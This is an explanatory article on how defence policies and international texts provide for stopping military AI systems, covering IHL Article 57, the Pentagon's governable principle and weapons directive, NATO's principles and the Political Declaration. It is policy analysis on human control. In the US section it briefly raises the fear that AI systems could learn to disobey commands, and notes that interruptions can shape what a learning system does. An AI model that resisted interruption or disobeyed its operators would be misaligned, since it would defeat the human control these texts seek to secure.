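# Provisions for stopping military AI systems in national defence policies and international texts

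## What it means to stop a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that find and strike targets, in software that advises commanders, and in support work such as navigation and maintenance. Since 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, governments and international bodies have produced a growing number of texts on how to keep such systems under control. Some of these texts contain a stopping provision, meaning a clause that calls for the ability to halt a system, whatever verb it uses. Others discuss human control at length but contain no such clause.

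In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, the law professor Rain Liivoja (2025) compared seven sets of principles, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, NATO, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, a US-sponsored Political Declaration and the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Only the American set, the NATO set and the Political Declaration had a separate principle or measure that included the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

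Stopping a military AI system can mean several different actions. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. The crew wants it to find an enemy radar, but half an hour later the video feed shows it turning towards a weather radar beside a village. If the crew had known in time, they could have refused to launch. Now they can abort the dive, if the radio link holds and the drone has enough height left to pull up. Some models can also fly home, so the crew might recall it. They might also switch off the function that picks targets and steer the drone by hand. If other drones make the same mistake, an officer well above the crew can withdraw the whole fleet from service until engineers find the fault. If a drone has no radio link, the only options are refusing to launch it and withdrawing the fleet.

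Most policy texts do not define the verbs they use for stopping a system, so this section uses working meanings. To disengage is to break off an attack or withdraw a system from its task, though the system may keep running. To abort is narrower and means breaking off one particular attack before the weapon strikes. To deactivate is to switch off a system or one of its functions. To override is to replace the machine's choice with a human one, for instance by forbidding a target that the software has selected, after which the system carries on. Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless without an outside command, through a timer or a battery that runs down. The law on mines has long included this idea.

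It also matters what kind of thing someone is trying to stop:

- With a launched munition, stopping means keeping one weapon from striking, often within seconds.
- With decision-support software, which analyses data or recommends targets but does not itself fire, stopping means that people cease to act on its output or switch it off.
- With a whole deployed system, such as an air-defence battery or a drone fleet, stopping means taking it off its task, and something else may then have to do its job.

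### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, required people to stop certain attacks long before anyone wrote a policy on AI. Its central text on this is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take. Under paragraph 2(b), in the version the United Nations publishes, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that" any one of three conditions is met: the objective is not a military one; it has special protection, as a building marked with a red cross does; or the attack can be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

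Suspending an attack means pausing it while someone checks the target, and cancelling it means ending it. NATO did both on 14 April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia. Jean-François Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that planners began to doubt that a convoy under attack was military, since Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large columns. They halted the strikes for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew found military and civilian vehicles mixed together, and NATO called off the attack. In Quéguiner's view, the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but they might still be liable for not having had them before the first bombs fell.

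Paragraph 2(b) is in the passive voice and names nobody, unlike paragraph 2(a), which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) when he wrote, reads paragraph 2(b) as binding people at every level, especially those who carry out the attack, because they may learn things that the planners did not know. In his example, from the same air campaign, a pilot who had already released a weapon at a radar site noticed a church close by and steered the weapon away to explode in the woods.

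Other lawyers have objected that a pilot or tank driver in a large coordinated operation cannot weigh the value of the whole plan against the harm from a single shot, so criminal responsibility should rest with whoever gave the order. Quéguiner accepts this difficulty but rejects their conclusion, arguing that a tank driver who is ordered to destroy a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it must at least hold fire until they can leave or superiors confirm the order. A drone crew watching its video feed is in much the same position.

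The British government takes a narrower view. The ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* records the government's understanding that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". This is sensible, since nobody can be at fault for failing to do the impossible, but it has the awkward consequence that the duty shrinks as autonomous weapons become harder to stop. If a munition has no radio link, its crew has no practical possibility of stopping it once it is in the air, so on the British reading they have no further duty under paragraph 2(b).

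The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. The ICRC accepts that the duty is to do everything *feasible* to cancel or suspend an attack, meaning everything practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. But it argues that the choice of an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a commander could feasibly have used a weapon that leaves time for a person to intervene, the rules on precautions may require that choice. On this argument, the duty already applies when someone chooses the weapon.

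The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also depends on when the attack begins. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when the weapon is activated or only when it selects a target. The ICRC argues that it starts at activation. If that is right, the duty applies throughout the weapon's search for a target. The same definition leaves decision-support software outside paragraph 2(b), because a list of recommended targets is not an act of violence. People who attack based on the list still have the duty, but the paragraph does not oblige anyone to switch off the software that produced it.

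None of this expressly requires a weapon to have a stop mechanism. Article 57 regulates what people do and does not mention switches, radio links or timers. How much it implies about design is disputed. Eric Talbot Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts that some attacks cannot be called back after launch, such as those using a missile or a shell from a field gun. He nevertheless holds that every autonomous weapon system must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, and that this is at least partly a design requirement, which states should test in the legal review of new weapons. The best reason for treating a shell and an autonomous weapon differently is probably that an autonomous weapon can stay in the air much longer, which leaves more time for new information to emerge. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition built to attack radars, can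 stay up for as long as nine hours, according to a description that Jensen quotes.

Liivoja is more cautious. In his view, the American and NATO principle of governability does not match any specific rule of law. The principle requires that a system fulfil its intended function and that people be able to stop it when it shows unintended behaviour. He notes, however, that a weapon that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can deactivate might count as one whose effects its users cannot limit, and Article 51(4)(c) of the Protocol prohibits attacks with such weapons. If the weapon operates for a long time, it also makes Article 57(2)(b) hard to obey. But Liivoja warns against confusing a legal duty with the means of fulfilling it or with what is merely prudent. A stop mechanism is mostly a means of fulfilling a duty. The ICRC goes further and holds that autonomous weapons need a design that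 lets users intervene in time, yet it also wants a new treaty to require this, which suggests that Article 57 does not already settle the point.

Military practice is more developed than the wording of policies and international texts. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and militaries have for years used defensive guns and vehicle-protection systems that let the user call off an attack.

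The Protocol does not bind every state, though 175 had ratified it by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. For these states, the argument depends on customary law, which develops from general state practice and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC lists the duty to cancel or suspend as Rule 19 in its study of customary law.

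### The kinds of text and their legal force

The texts that mention stopping, or conspicuously do not, range from orders within a single ministry to drafts for a worldwide treaty.

| Kind of text | Example | What it can oblige anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal directive | The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons | Binds the ministry's own staff and forces; the ministry can amend it or grant exceptions |
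| Ethical principle | The US principles of 2020, NATO's of 2021 | Creates no duty in international law; takes effect through directives, contracts and testing |
| Political declaration | The Political Declaration of 2023 | Commits the endorsing governments politically; no court can enforce it |
| Summit outcome | The REAIM Blueprint for Action of 2024 | Records what the supporting states were willing to affirm |
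| General Assembly resolution | The resolutions on autonomous weapons of 2023 and 2024 | Recommends; can also request reports and convene talks |
| Treaty | Additional Protocol I | Binds each state that joins, subject to any valid reservation; a breach makes the state legally responsible |

An internal directive can have more practical effect than a declaration signed by dozens of countries, because an officer who ignores the directive has disobeyed their employer, while a government that ignores the declaration risks embarrassment. However, the directive gives other countries and civilians threatened by a drone no right to demand compliance.

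Ministries turn principles from non-binding texts into instructions. Liivoja shows how Britain's rather vague principle of "human-centricity" became, in a later directive, an order to identify everyone whom a system affects and to assess the effect on each group. Declarations can also be a step towards binding law. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper in support of a working group under the Political Declaration, describes the declaration as nonbinding and intended to build consensus on norms. Liivoja adds that such principles may help lawyers interpret existing rules. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. When the UN expert group met for its final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, it had draft elements to consider, and the ICRC (2026) was still proposing additions for "any future legally binding instrument".

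### Five questions for every text

These texts differ widely, but they can be compared on five points: what triggers the stop, who or what performs it, which systems it applies to, how fast it happens, and how binding the provision is.

Under Article 57, the trigger for stopping a system is a fact about the target or the expected harm. In the American and NATO principles, it is behaviour that the system's designers or users did not intend. Either trigger can occur without the other. Liivoja gives the example of an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire. It breaks no rule of IHL, because none protects soldiers from their own side, but it clearly fails the test of governability. Conversely, if a crowd gathers around an enemy truck as a munition flies towards it, the law may require the crew to call off the attack even though the munition is working as intended.

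An operator, a commander or the machine itself could perform the stop. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgements about an attack, and that a self-deactivation feature does not on its own satisfy the duty to take precautions. Jensen denies that Article 57 requires human judgement, and would let a system cancel an attack based on evidence it has gathered itself. A clause that calls for "the ability to deactivate" without specifying who or what performs the deactivation is compatible with both views.

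A provision can cover only lethal autonomous weapons or every military use of AI, including back-office software. A broader provision is not always stronger, because the same wording must cover actions that have little in common technically, such as switching off a planning tool and aborting a weapon's dive.

Policies and international texts usually specify only in general terms how quickly a system must stop, if they mention speed at all. The ICRC asks that users be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", which can only be judged case by case. Twenty minutes was quick enough for aircraft that could hold off from a convoy, but would be too slow to stop a munition in its final dive. Some weapons select and strike targets so fast that no person could intervene.

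How strongly a provision commits states depends partly on the kind of text and partly on the verb. Article 57(2)(b) is part of a binding treaty and uses "shall", while the non-binding Political Declaration lists measures that "should be implemented".

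## The United States: the "governable" principle and the Pentagon's weapons directive

American policy on stopping military AI rests on two documents. In February 2020 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) adopted five ethical principles for all its uses of AI, and the last of them, "governable", contains a stopping provision. Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers only autonomy in weapons but is more exact about how a weapon must behave and who must check it. NATO and the Political Declaration later took up the governable principle, whose wording an American advisory board had argued over in 2019.

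### How the principle got its wording

The principles grew out of a protest at Google, where some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify suspected militants. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's talent and feared more such resistance. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee under the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The Board spent 15 months on the task and consulted more than 100 experts.

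The Defense Innovation Board published its proposal, *AI Principles*, on 31 October 2019. It had already rewritten the stopping clause once, and the Pentagon rewrote the clause again before adopting it.

| Element | Board's draft | Board's final text, October 2019 | Pentagon's text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | AI systems "should be designed and engineered" | Unchanged | The department "will design and engineer" |
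| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | Unchanged | "unintended consequences" |
| How the stop happens | "disengage or deactivate" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" |
| What triggers the stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Unchanged | "unintended behavior" |

The Board's own change concerned who or what stops the system. The draft left this open, and Klare reports that some members thought it left too much to chance. According to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019), one of them, Danny Hillis, was adamant that the clause should include the word "human". The Board's wording, "human or automated", includes the word but still allows a system that only a machine can switch off. Another member, Michael McQuade, said that the language was neutral about whether a person, a conventional automated system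 or an AI controlled the off switch. McQuade's concern was having a way to detect that a system was doing something it was not meant to do.

An automated stop does not have to use AI. One board member, a Google executive, suggested that ordinary software with fixed if-then rules could monitor the less predictable AI, or that a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared this to the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which stopped the machine guns from firing when a propeller blade was in the way.

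On the question of who stops a system, the Pentagon in effect returned to the draft that the Board had discarded. The official wording, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, mentions neither humans nor automation. According to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department, and maintained that the final version kept the "spirit and intent" of the Board's proposal. That general explanation does not show why the lawyers cut the references to humans and automation.

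Both versions allow either kind of stop, but the deletion removed an explicit mention of humans that people arguing for a human-operated stop could have cited. Some readers have restored the mention. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, says human operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system under the adopted principle, although its wording mentions no operators. Shanahan's own paraphrase, which PBS quoted, is closer to the text. He said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

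Cutting "escalatory" did not narrow the trigger either, because unintended escalation is still unintended behaviour. But it removed the only indication of what kind of behaviour the Board feared. The Board worried that AI systems on opposing sides might react to one another in ways nobody had planned, and compared this to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that trading programs can set off. Klare considered this the part of the principle that most concerned arms control specialists, because it affects whether commanders can keep a crisis, especially a nuclear one, from escalating by accident.

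### Why the Board did not ask for a universal off switch

A supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives the reasoning, partly in a footnote. The Board considered whether the Pentagon should build AI systems that people can disable completely. It noted that the armed forces already use weapons without AI that they cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". It also thought it reasonable to fear that AI systems would learn to disobey commands. The principle is a compromise between these two concerns. Jensen, by contrast, would set the higher bar for autonomous weapons.

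The Board recommended measures that vary with the system and its use, rather than a universal switch. It said designers should work out in advance how a system might fail and, where appropriate, build it so that people can isolate or safely interrupt it. An AI system should also detect when it has left the conditions it was built for, and might then have to ask a human operator for guidance or halt. The Board thought this less important for mature, low-risk uses.

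Interrupting a machine that keeps learning while in use can change what it learns. If operators halt a patrol robot every time it enters a certain street, the robot may learn to avoid the street, even when it has a task there. The Board acknowledged that safe interruption of such systems "is no easy task", but pointed to research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning systems can learn the best behaviour despite interruptions.

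The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, had proposed a firmer rule to the Board, under which any autonomous system that lost contact with its operators would deactivate automatically. The final principle contains no such rule. An enemy could exploit one by jamming the radio link to disable the weapon, but nobody can correct a weapon that has lost its link.

### What the directive requires of a weapon

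The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous weapon systems and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon system. Stand-alone software that recommends targets therefore falls outside the directive, though the governable principle covers it.

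The directive's main stopping rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For example, if a commander sends a loitering munition to search ten square kilometres for one hour, the munition must end the attack or get new instructions when the hour is up. The directive itself gives no figures for the time or area.

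Under this rule, the weapon stops itself when it cannot finish within its limits, whether or not anyone has noticed a mistake. But a munition that attacks a weather radar inside the search area after 30 minutes has broken neither the time limit nor the area limit, so those limits would not stop it. The 2023 text adds "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which might catch some such errors, but only if someone has anticipated them.

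The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a time limit but no area limit. The revised directive added an area limit, which means that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. A smaller change also tightened the rule. Under the 2012 wording, a weapon had to "seek" an operator's input before continuing, and now it has to "obtain" it. But Scharre notes that another change loosened the requirements for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now need only "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

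A second rule requires the interface between people and the weapon to "provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This is the directive's most direct provision on deactivation and has been in place since 2012. It applies to functions, so an operator might switch off automatic target selection while the weapon keeps flying. It does not specify how fast the procedures must work or whether they must still work after launch.

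The directive allows the Pentagon to approve an autonomous weapon whose attack no one can stop, provided that the weapon meets its other conditions. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes, but is not limited to, operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which are designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails.

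The 2012 directive also explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if they lost their radio link, they would not start selecting and engaging targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical difference may be small, because a drone designed to choose its own targets once its link fails would have an autonomous mode and so would probably still need senior approval.

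### Review, exemptions and waivers

Unless they are exempt, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding (operational use). For most projects, formal development begins after an early design review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If the officials refuse approval, the directive's flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the system.

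At the first review, the officials verify that the design includes the terminate-or-ask rule. At the second, they verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions, and that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming is slower than aborting an attack, but it can keep a fault from recurring across a whole fleet. An approved weapon needs new approvals if the department substantially changes its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment.

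Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

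These exemptions give developers a reason to include a means of stopping the weapon. A defensive gun may skip the senior review only if it has an operator override. Exempt weapons must still follow the general design rules, including the terminate-or-ask rule, and go through the ordinary approval process for new weapons.

The supervision requirement has loosened, however. Scharre explains that the 2012 exemption required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version lets them supervise it over a network, so the Pentagon could now put a supervised defensive system on an uncrewed ship without senior approval. If that system malfunctions and the connection fails, there may be nobody on board to shut it down.

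The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive excluded the weapon's legal review from this waiver. The new clause lacks that exclusion, though another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. As worded, the waiver leaves the terminate-or-ask rule in force but removes the senior officials' check that a weapon follows it, which weakens the rule in practice.

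### How a directive differs from a principle

The governable principle has no approval procedure of its own and does not specify what evidence would show that a system meets it. When the Pentagon adopted the five principles, it made Shanahan's centre the focal point for implementing them. According to Klare, Shanahan said at the time that writing them "was the easy part" and that the hard part was understanding where they needed to apply. Route Fifty's *Pentagon outlines AI ethics principles* (2020) reports that he had in mind using "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask contractors how they planned to follow the principles, and was "not suggesting enforcement at the beginning".

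A principle can still guide what leaders do. In 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin promised to "adjust, improve, or even disable" any AI system that did not behave as intended (Breaking Defense, 2021). The promise concerns the department withdrawing or repairing a faulty system.

The directive, by contrast, assigns duties to particular offices. The acquisition chief, for example, must make sure that programmes document why a weapon does not need the senior review. Scharre likens this to adding a box to tick, since nothing in the acquisition process under the old directive forced anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review. Commanders in the field must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval.

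The Pentagon's weapons directive, revised in 2023, restates all five AI principles and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. It also instructs the department's research and AI chiefs to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. Since the revision, the governable principle has had the force of an internal order for these weapons. Its force for other AI, such as a maintenance program or stand-alone targeting software, depends on other policies.

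### Is the flexibility justified?

The Pentagon has good reasons not to want a single rule for stopping AI systems. The same principle has to cover both software that predicts engine failures and systems that shoot down missiles. A ship under attack from dozens of missiles may have only seconds to respond, and switching off its defences at the wrong moment could kill the crew. A remote stop command also needs a communications link, which an enemy might jam or take over. The directive accepts some risk for reasons like these. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the definition.

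Critics think this leaves too much to the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urged the United States to make the reviews transparent, limit the use of waivers, and adopt national law and a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to the clinic, the directive could make such weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them. If reviews stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon passed because someone can stop it or because officials found the remaining risk acceptable. The department's own intentions also determine when the requirement to stop a weapon applies, because reckless behaviour that its designers and commanders wanted does not count as unintended.

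Leaving the method of stopping a weapon open is easier to defend than leaving it unclear whether the weapon can be stopped. The Pentagon could let each programme choose a radio command, a timer or a hardware cut-out, and still require it to record who can stop the weapon, until what moment, and what happens if the link fails. Neither the principle nor the directive expressly requires this. Missiles that cannot be recalled would still be allowed under such a requirement, but the officials who approve them and the commanders who use them would know the last moment at which they could stop one.

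### Changes in 2026

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons policy within 90 days, a deadline that passed by the end of September. It is unclear whether a new directive has replaced the 2023 one, so the rules described above are best read as those of January 2023. The definitions are also disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them. The outcome of this dispute matters a good deal for stopping provisions because the definitions determine which weapons need senior review and which count as supervised.

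The standing of the 2020 principles is also less clear than it was. The Pentagon now keeps its announcement of them in a historical collection on its website, with a warning that some of the material may be outdated. Archiving the announcement does not repeal the principles, and they apply to AI in weapons while the 2023 directive is in force. It is harder to establish whether they still bind the rest of the department.

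Congress might put some of the rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition, and spell out what it involves. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, include "methods for intervention or termination" and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and record how they selected targets.

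This goes beyond the directive, which provides for such intervention only in operator-supervised weapons. The draft would also write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising its own policy. It would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be the most useful part for judging whether stop mechanisms work, since the public now has little evidence either way.

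The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Republican majority accepted provisions that largely follow a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Enforcement could also be a problem, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that the systems work as expected against realistic opponents, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

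Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations. The command's mission, according to the memo, is "to rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. The 2023 directive applies to all combatant commands, so the new commander would need specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside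 the terms of its exemption.

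## NATO and the Political Declaration on military AI

NATO adopted a version of the Pentagon's governable principle in October 2021, and in 2023 the United States included another version in a Political Declaration that more than 50 governments have endorsed. The Pentagon's principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The Declaration's wording is softer, mentioning disengagement and deactivation only as examples of how a state might respond to unintended behaviour.

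### NATO's principle of governability

The American wording appeared in NATO's magazine, *NATO Review*, nine months after the Pentagon adopted it. The article (NATO, 2020) cited "certain national principles" and linked governability to the ability "to disengage or deactivate in case of unintended behaviour". These principles were almost certainly American, because the United States was still the only country with ethical principles for military AI in August 2021, according to *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021).

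NATO had a practical reason to want common principles, because one ally may refuse to operate alongside another's drone if it considers the drone unsafe. Stanley-Lockman quotes a senior NATO commander, General Denis Mercier, who warned in 2018 that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together". She suggests that several smaller allies may have been waiting for a NATO position before working out their own.

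In October 2021 NATO published six Principles of Responsible Use as part of its first AI strategy. Under the principle of governability, AI applications will allow for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when systems show unintended behaviour. The words "such as" are new, and they mean that allies must be able to take some step but can choose which. For example, if an air-defence system began to mistake airliners for missiles, its crew might narrow the sector it can fire into and leave it running. But a weapon that no one could influence after launch would fail the principle as worded.

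NATO also added "appropriate human-machine interaction" to the principle, but did not define the phrase or specify that a human must do the stopping. The principles cover every type of AI application throughout its life. The allies "commit to ensuring" that the applications they develop and consider for deployment will comply. This is firm language for a political text, but the strategy sets no penalty for an ally that falls short. It calls the principles a "baseline" and notes that some allies have their own.

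The 2021 wording still seems to apply under the revised strategy of July 2024. NATO released only a summary when its leaders announced the revision, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The summary lists the six principles by name but does not reword governability or mention disengagement or deactivation.

Governability may have become harder to apply, however. It depends on knowing a system's intended function, and the revised strategy draws attention to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. The more a model can do, the harder it is to say which of its behaviours are unintended. NATO's separate principle of reliability helps somewhat, because it requires "explicit, well-defined use cases", so an ally can at least judge the model against its assigned use.

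### Does NATO test whether systems can be stopped?

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each ally appoints a member. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) calls it the focal point for the alliance's efforts to govern AI responsibly and help put the six principles into practice.

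The board's first big task was a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check their projects. Work began on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). Digital Watch's *NATO to develop AI certification standard* reports that the standard was meant to cover governability, among other subjects. It is unclear whether the board finished the standard, or whether the standard would require developers to show that a system can be stopped.

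The 2024 summary suggests that much of the work remained to be done. It says that NATO needs to better understand who can test and certify AI, and should develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices". It also says that allied test facilities need to be able to determine whether an application complies with the principles. Presumably this includes governability, but neither strategy describes a test of whether a system can be stopped. Such a test might present a drone with a decoy it is likely to misidentify, order it to abort, and measure how long it takes to stop, then repeat the trial with the radio link jammed.

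### Two versions of the Political Declaration

The United States took its principle beyond NATO with the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which it unveiled on 16 February at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) reports that no other country publicly signed up to that version. A revised version followed in November, after negotiations in which, Depp writes, governments haggled over individual words.

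The table compares the twelve clauses of the February text with the November text. The February clauses come from Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, and the November text comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "effective steps" to ensure that AI "will only be used" lawfully | "appropriate steps" to ensure that AI "will be used" lawfully; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
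| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of decisions about using them | No clause |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" AI with high-consequence applications | "All" removed; officials should oversee such AI "effectively and appropriately" |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Care by personnel | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
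| Unintended bias | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" |
| Documentation | Auditable | Transparent to and auditable by "relevant defense personnel" |
| Training | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | Also reduces automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much |
| Defined uses | "explicit, well-defined uses" | Unchanged |
| Testing | Systems that keep learning undergo monitoring | States ensure that safety features have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring" |
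| Safeguards | Systems "possess" the ability to disengage or deactivate | "appropriate safeguards", with disengaging or deactivating as an example |
| Further talks | Should continue and cover exports | Now among the closing commitments; exports not mentioned |

Some of these changes strengthened the text. Under the testing clause, for instance, monitoring became optional, but states should now ensure the result it was meant to achieve. Under the closing commitments, endorsing states "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. The official text keeps the commitment to further talks, although Depp reports that it disappeared.

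The nuclear clause was the most prominent one dropped. According to Depp, many governments feared that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimise those weapons. Depp considers the other changes improvements or very minor, but does not discuss the rewritten stopping clause.

### From a required ability to an example

Under the February text, states "should design and engineer" their military AI to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that showed unintended behaviour. They should also implement "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures. Although the text was non-binding, it made the ability to stop a system a fixed requirement, and the other safeguards were additional.

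The November version made the safeguards themselves the requirement. Under paragraph J, states "should implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures", "such as" the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Disengaging is therefore only an example of a response, and the ability to respond is only an example of a safeguard. This is weaker than NATO's principle, which requires the ability to take some step in response.

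A state could therefore leave out any means of disengaging or deactivating a weapon and still comply. For example, it could buy loitering munitions with no radio link and no self-destruct timer, test their target recognition thoroughly, forbid their use near towns, and argue that the testing and the ban were appropriate safeguards. Such a purchase would have been at odds with the February text, because the munitions would not "possess" the ability to stop. The November text also dropped "design and engineer" from this clause, so a safeguard can be an order to the troops and need not be part of the machine, though a state with no safeguards at all would still fall short.

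The introductory wording changed in the same direction. In February the measures were to be "applied across the life cycle" of a system and implemented in its "development, deployment, and use". The November text has "relevant stages throughout the life cycle" and "development, deployment, or use". The new wording makes it easier to argue that careful development can make up for having no way to intervene later.

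Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and the law professor Chris Jenks read it more strictly. In a commentary that shares the Declaration's title, they say that safeguards should be more stringent when the consequences of failure are more serious (Steene and Jenks, 2023). On that reading, a state would struggle to justify using a long-flying weapon over a populated area if it could not stop the weapon. But the commentary does not bind the endorsing governments, and each decides for itself what is appropriate.

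There is a reasonable case for the looser wording. Steene and Jenks point out that paragraph J covers all military AI, including payroll and recruitment software, for which an emergency stop may matter little. Their example of a safeguard is an AI system that monitors a space rocket and, if something goes wrong, destroys it faster than people could. The AI is the stop mechanism in this example, so deactivating it would make the launch more dangerous. The example also shows that they accept a stop that no human performs.

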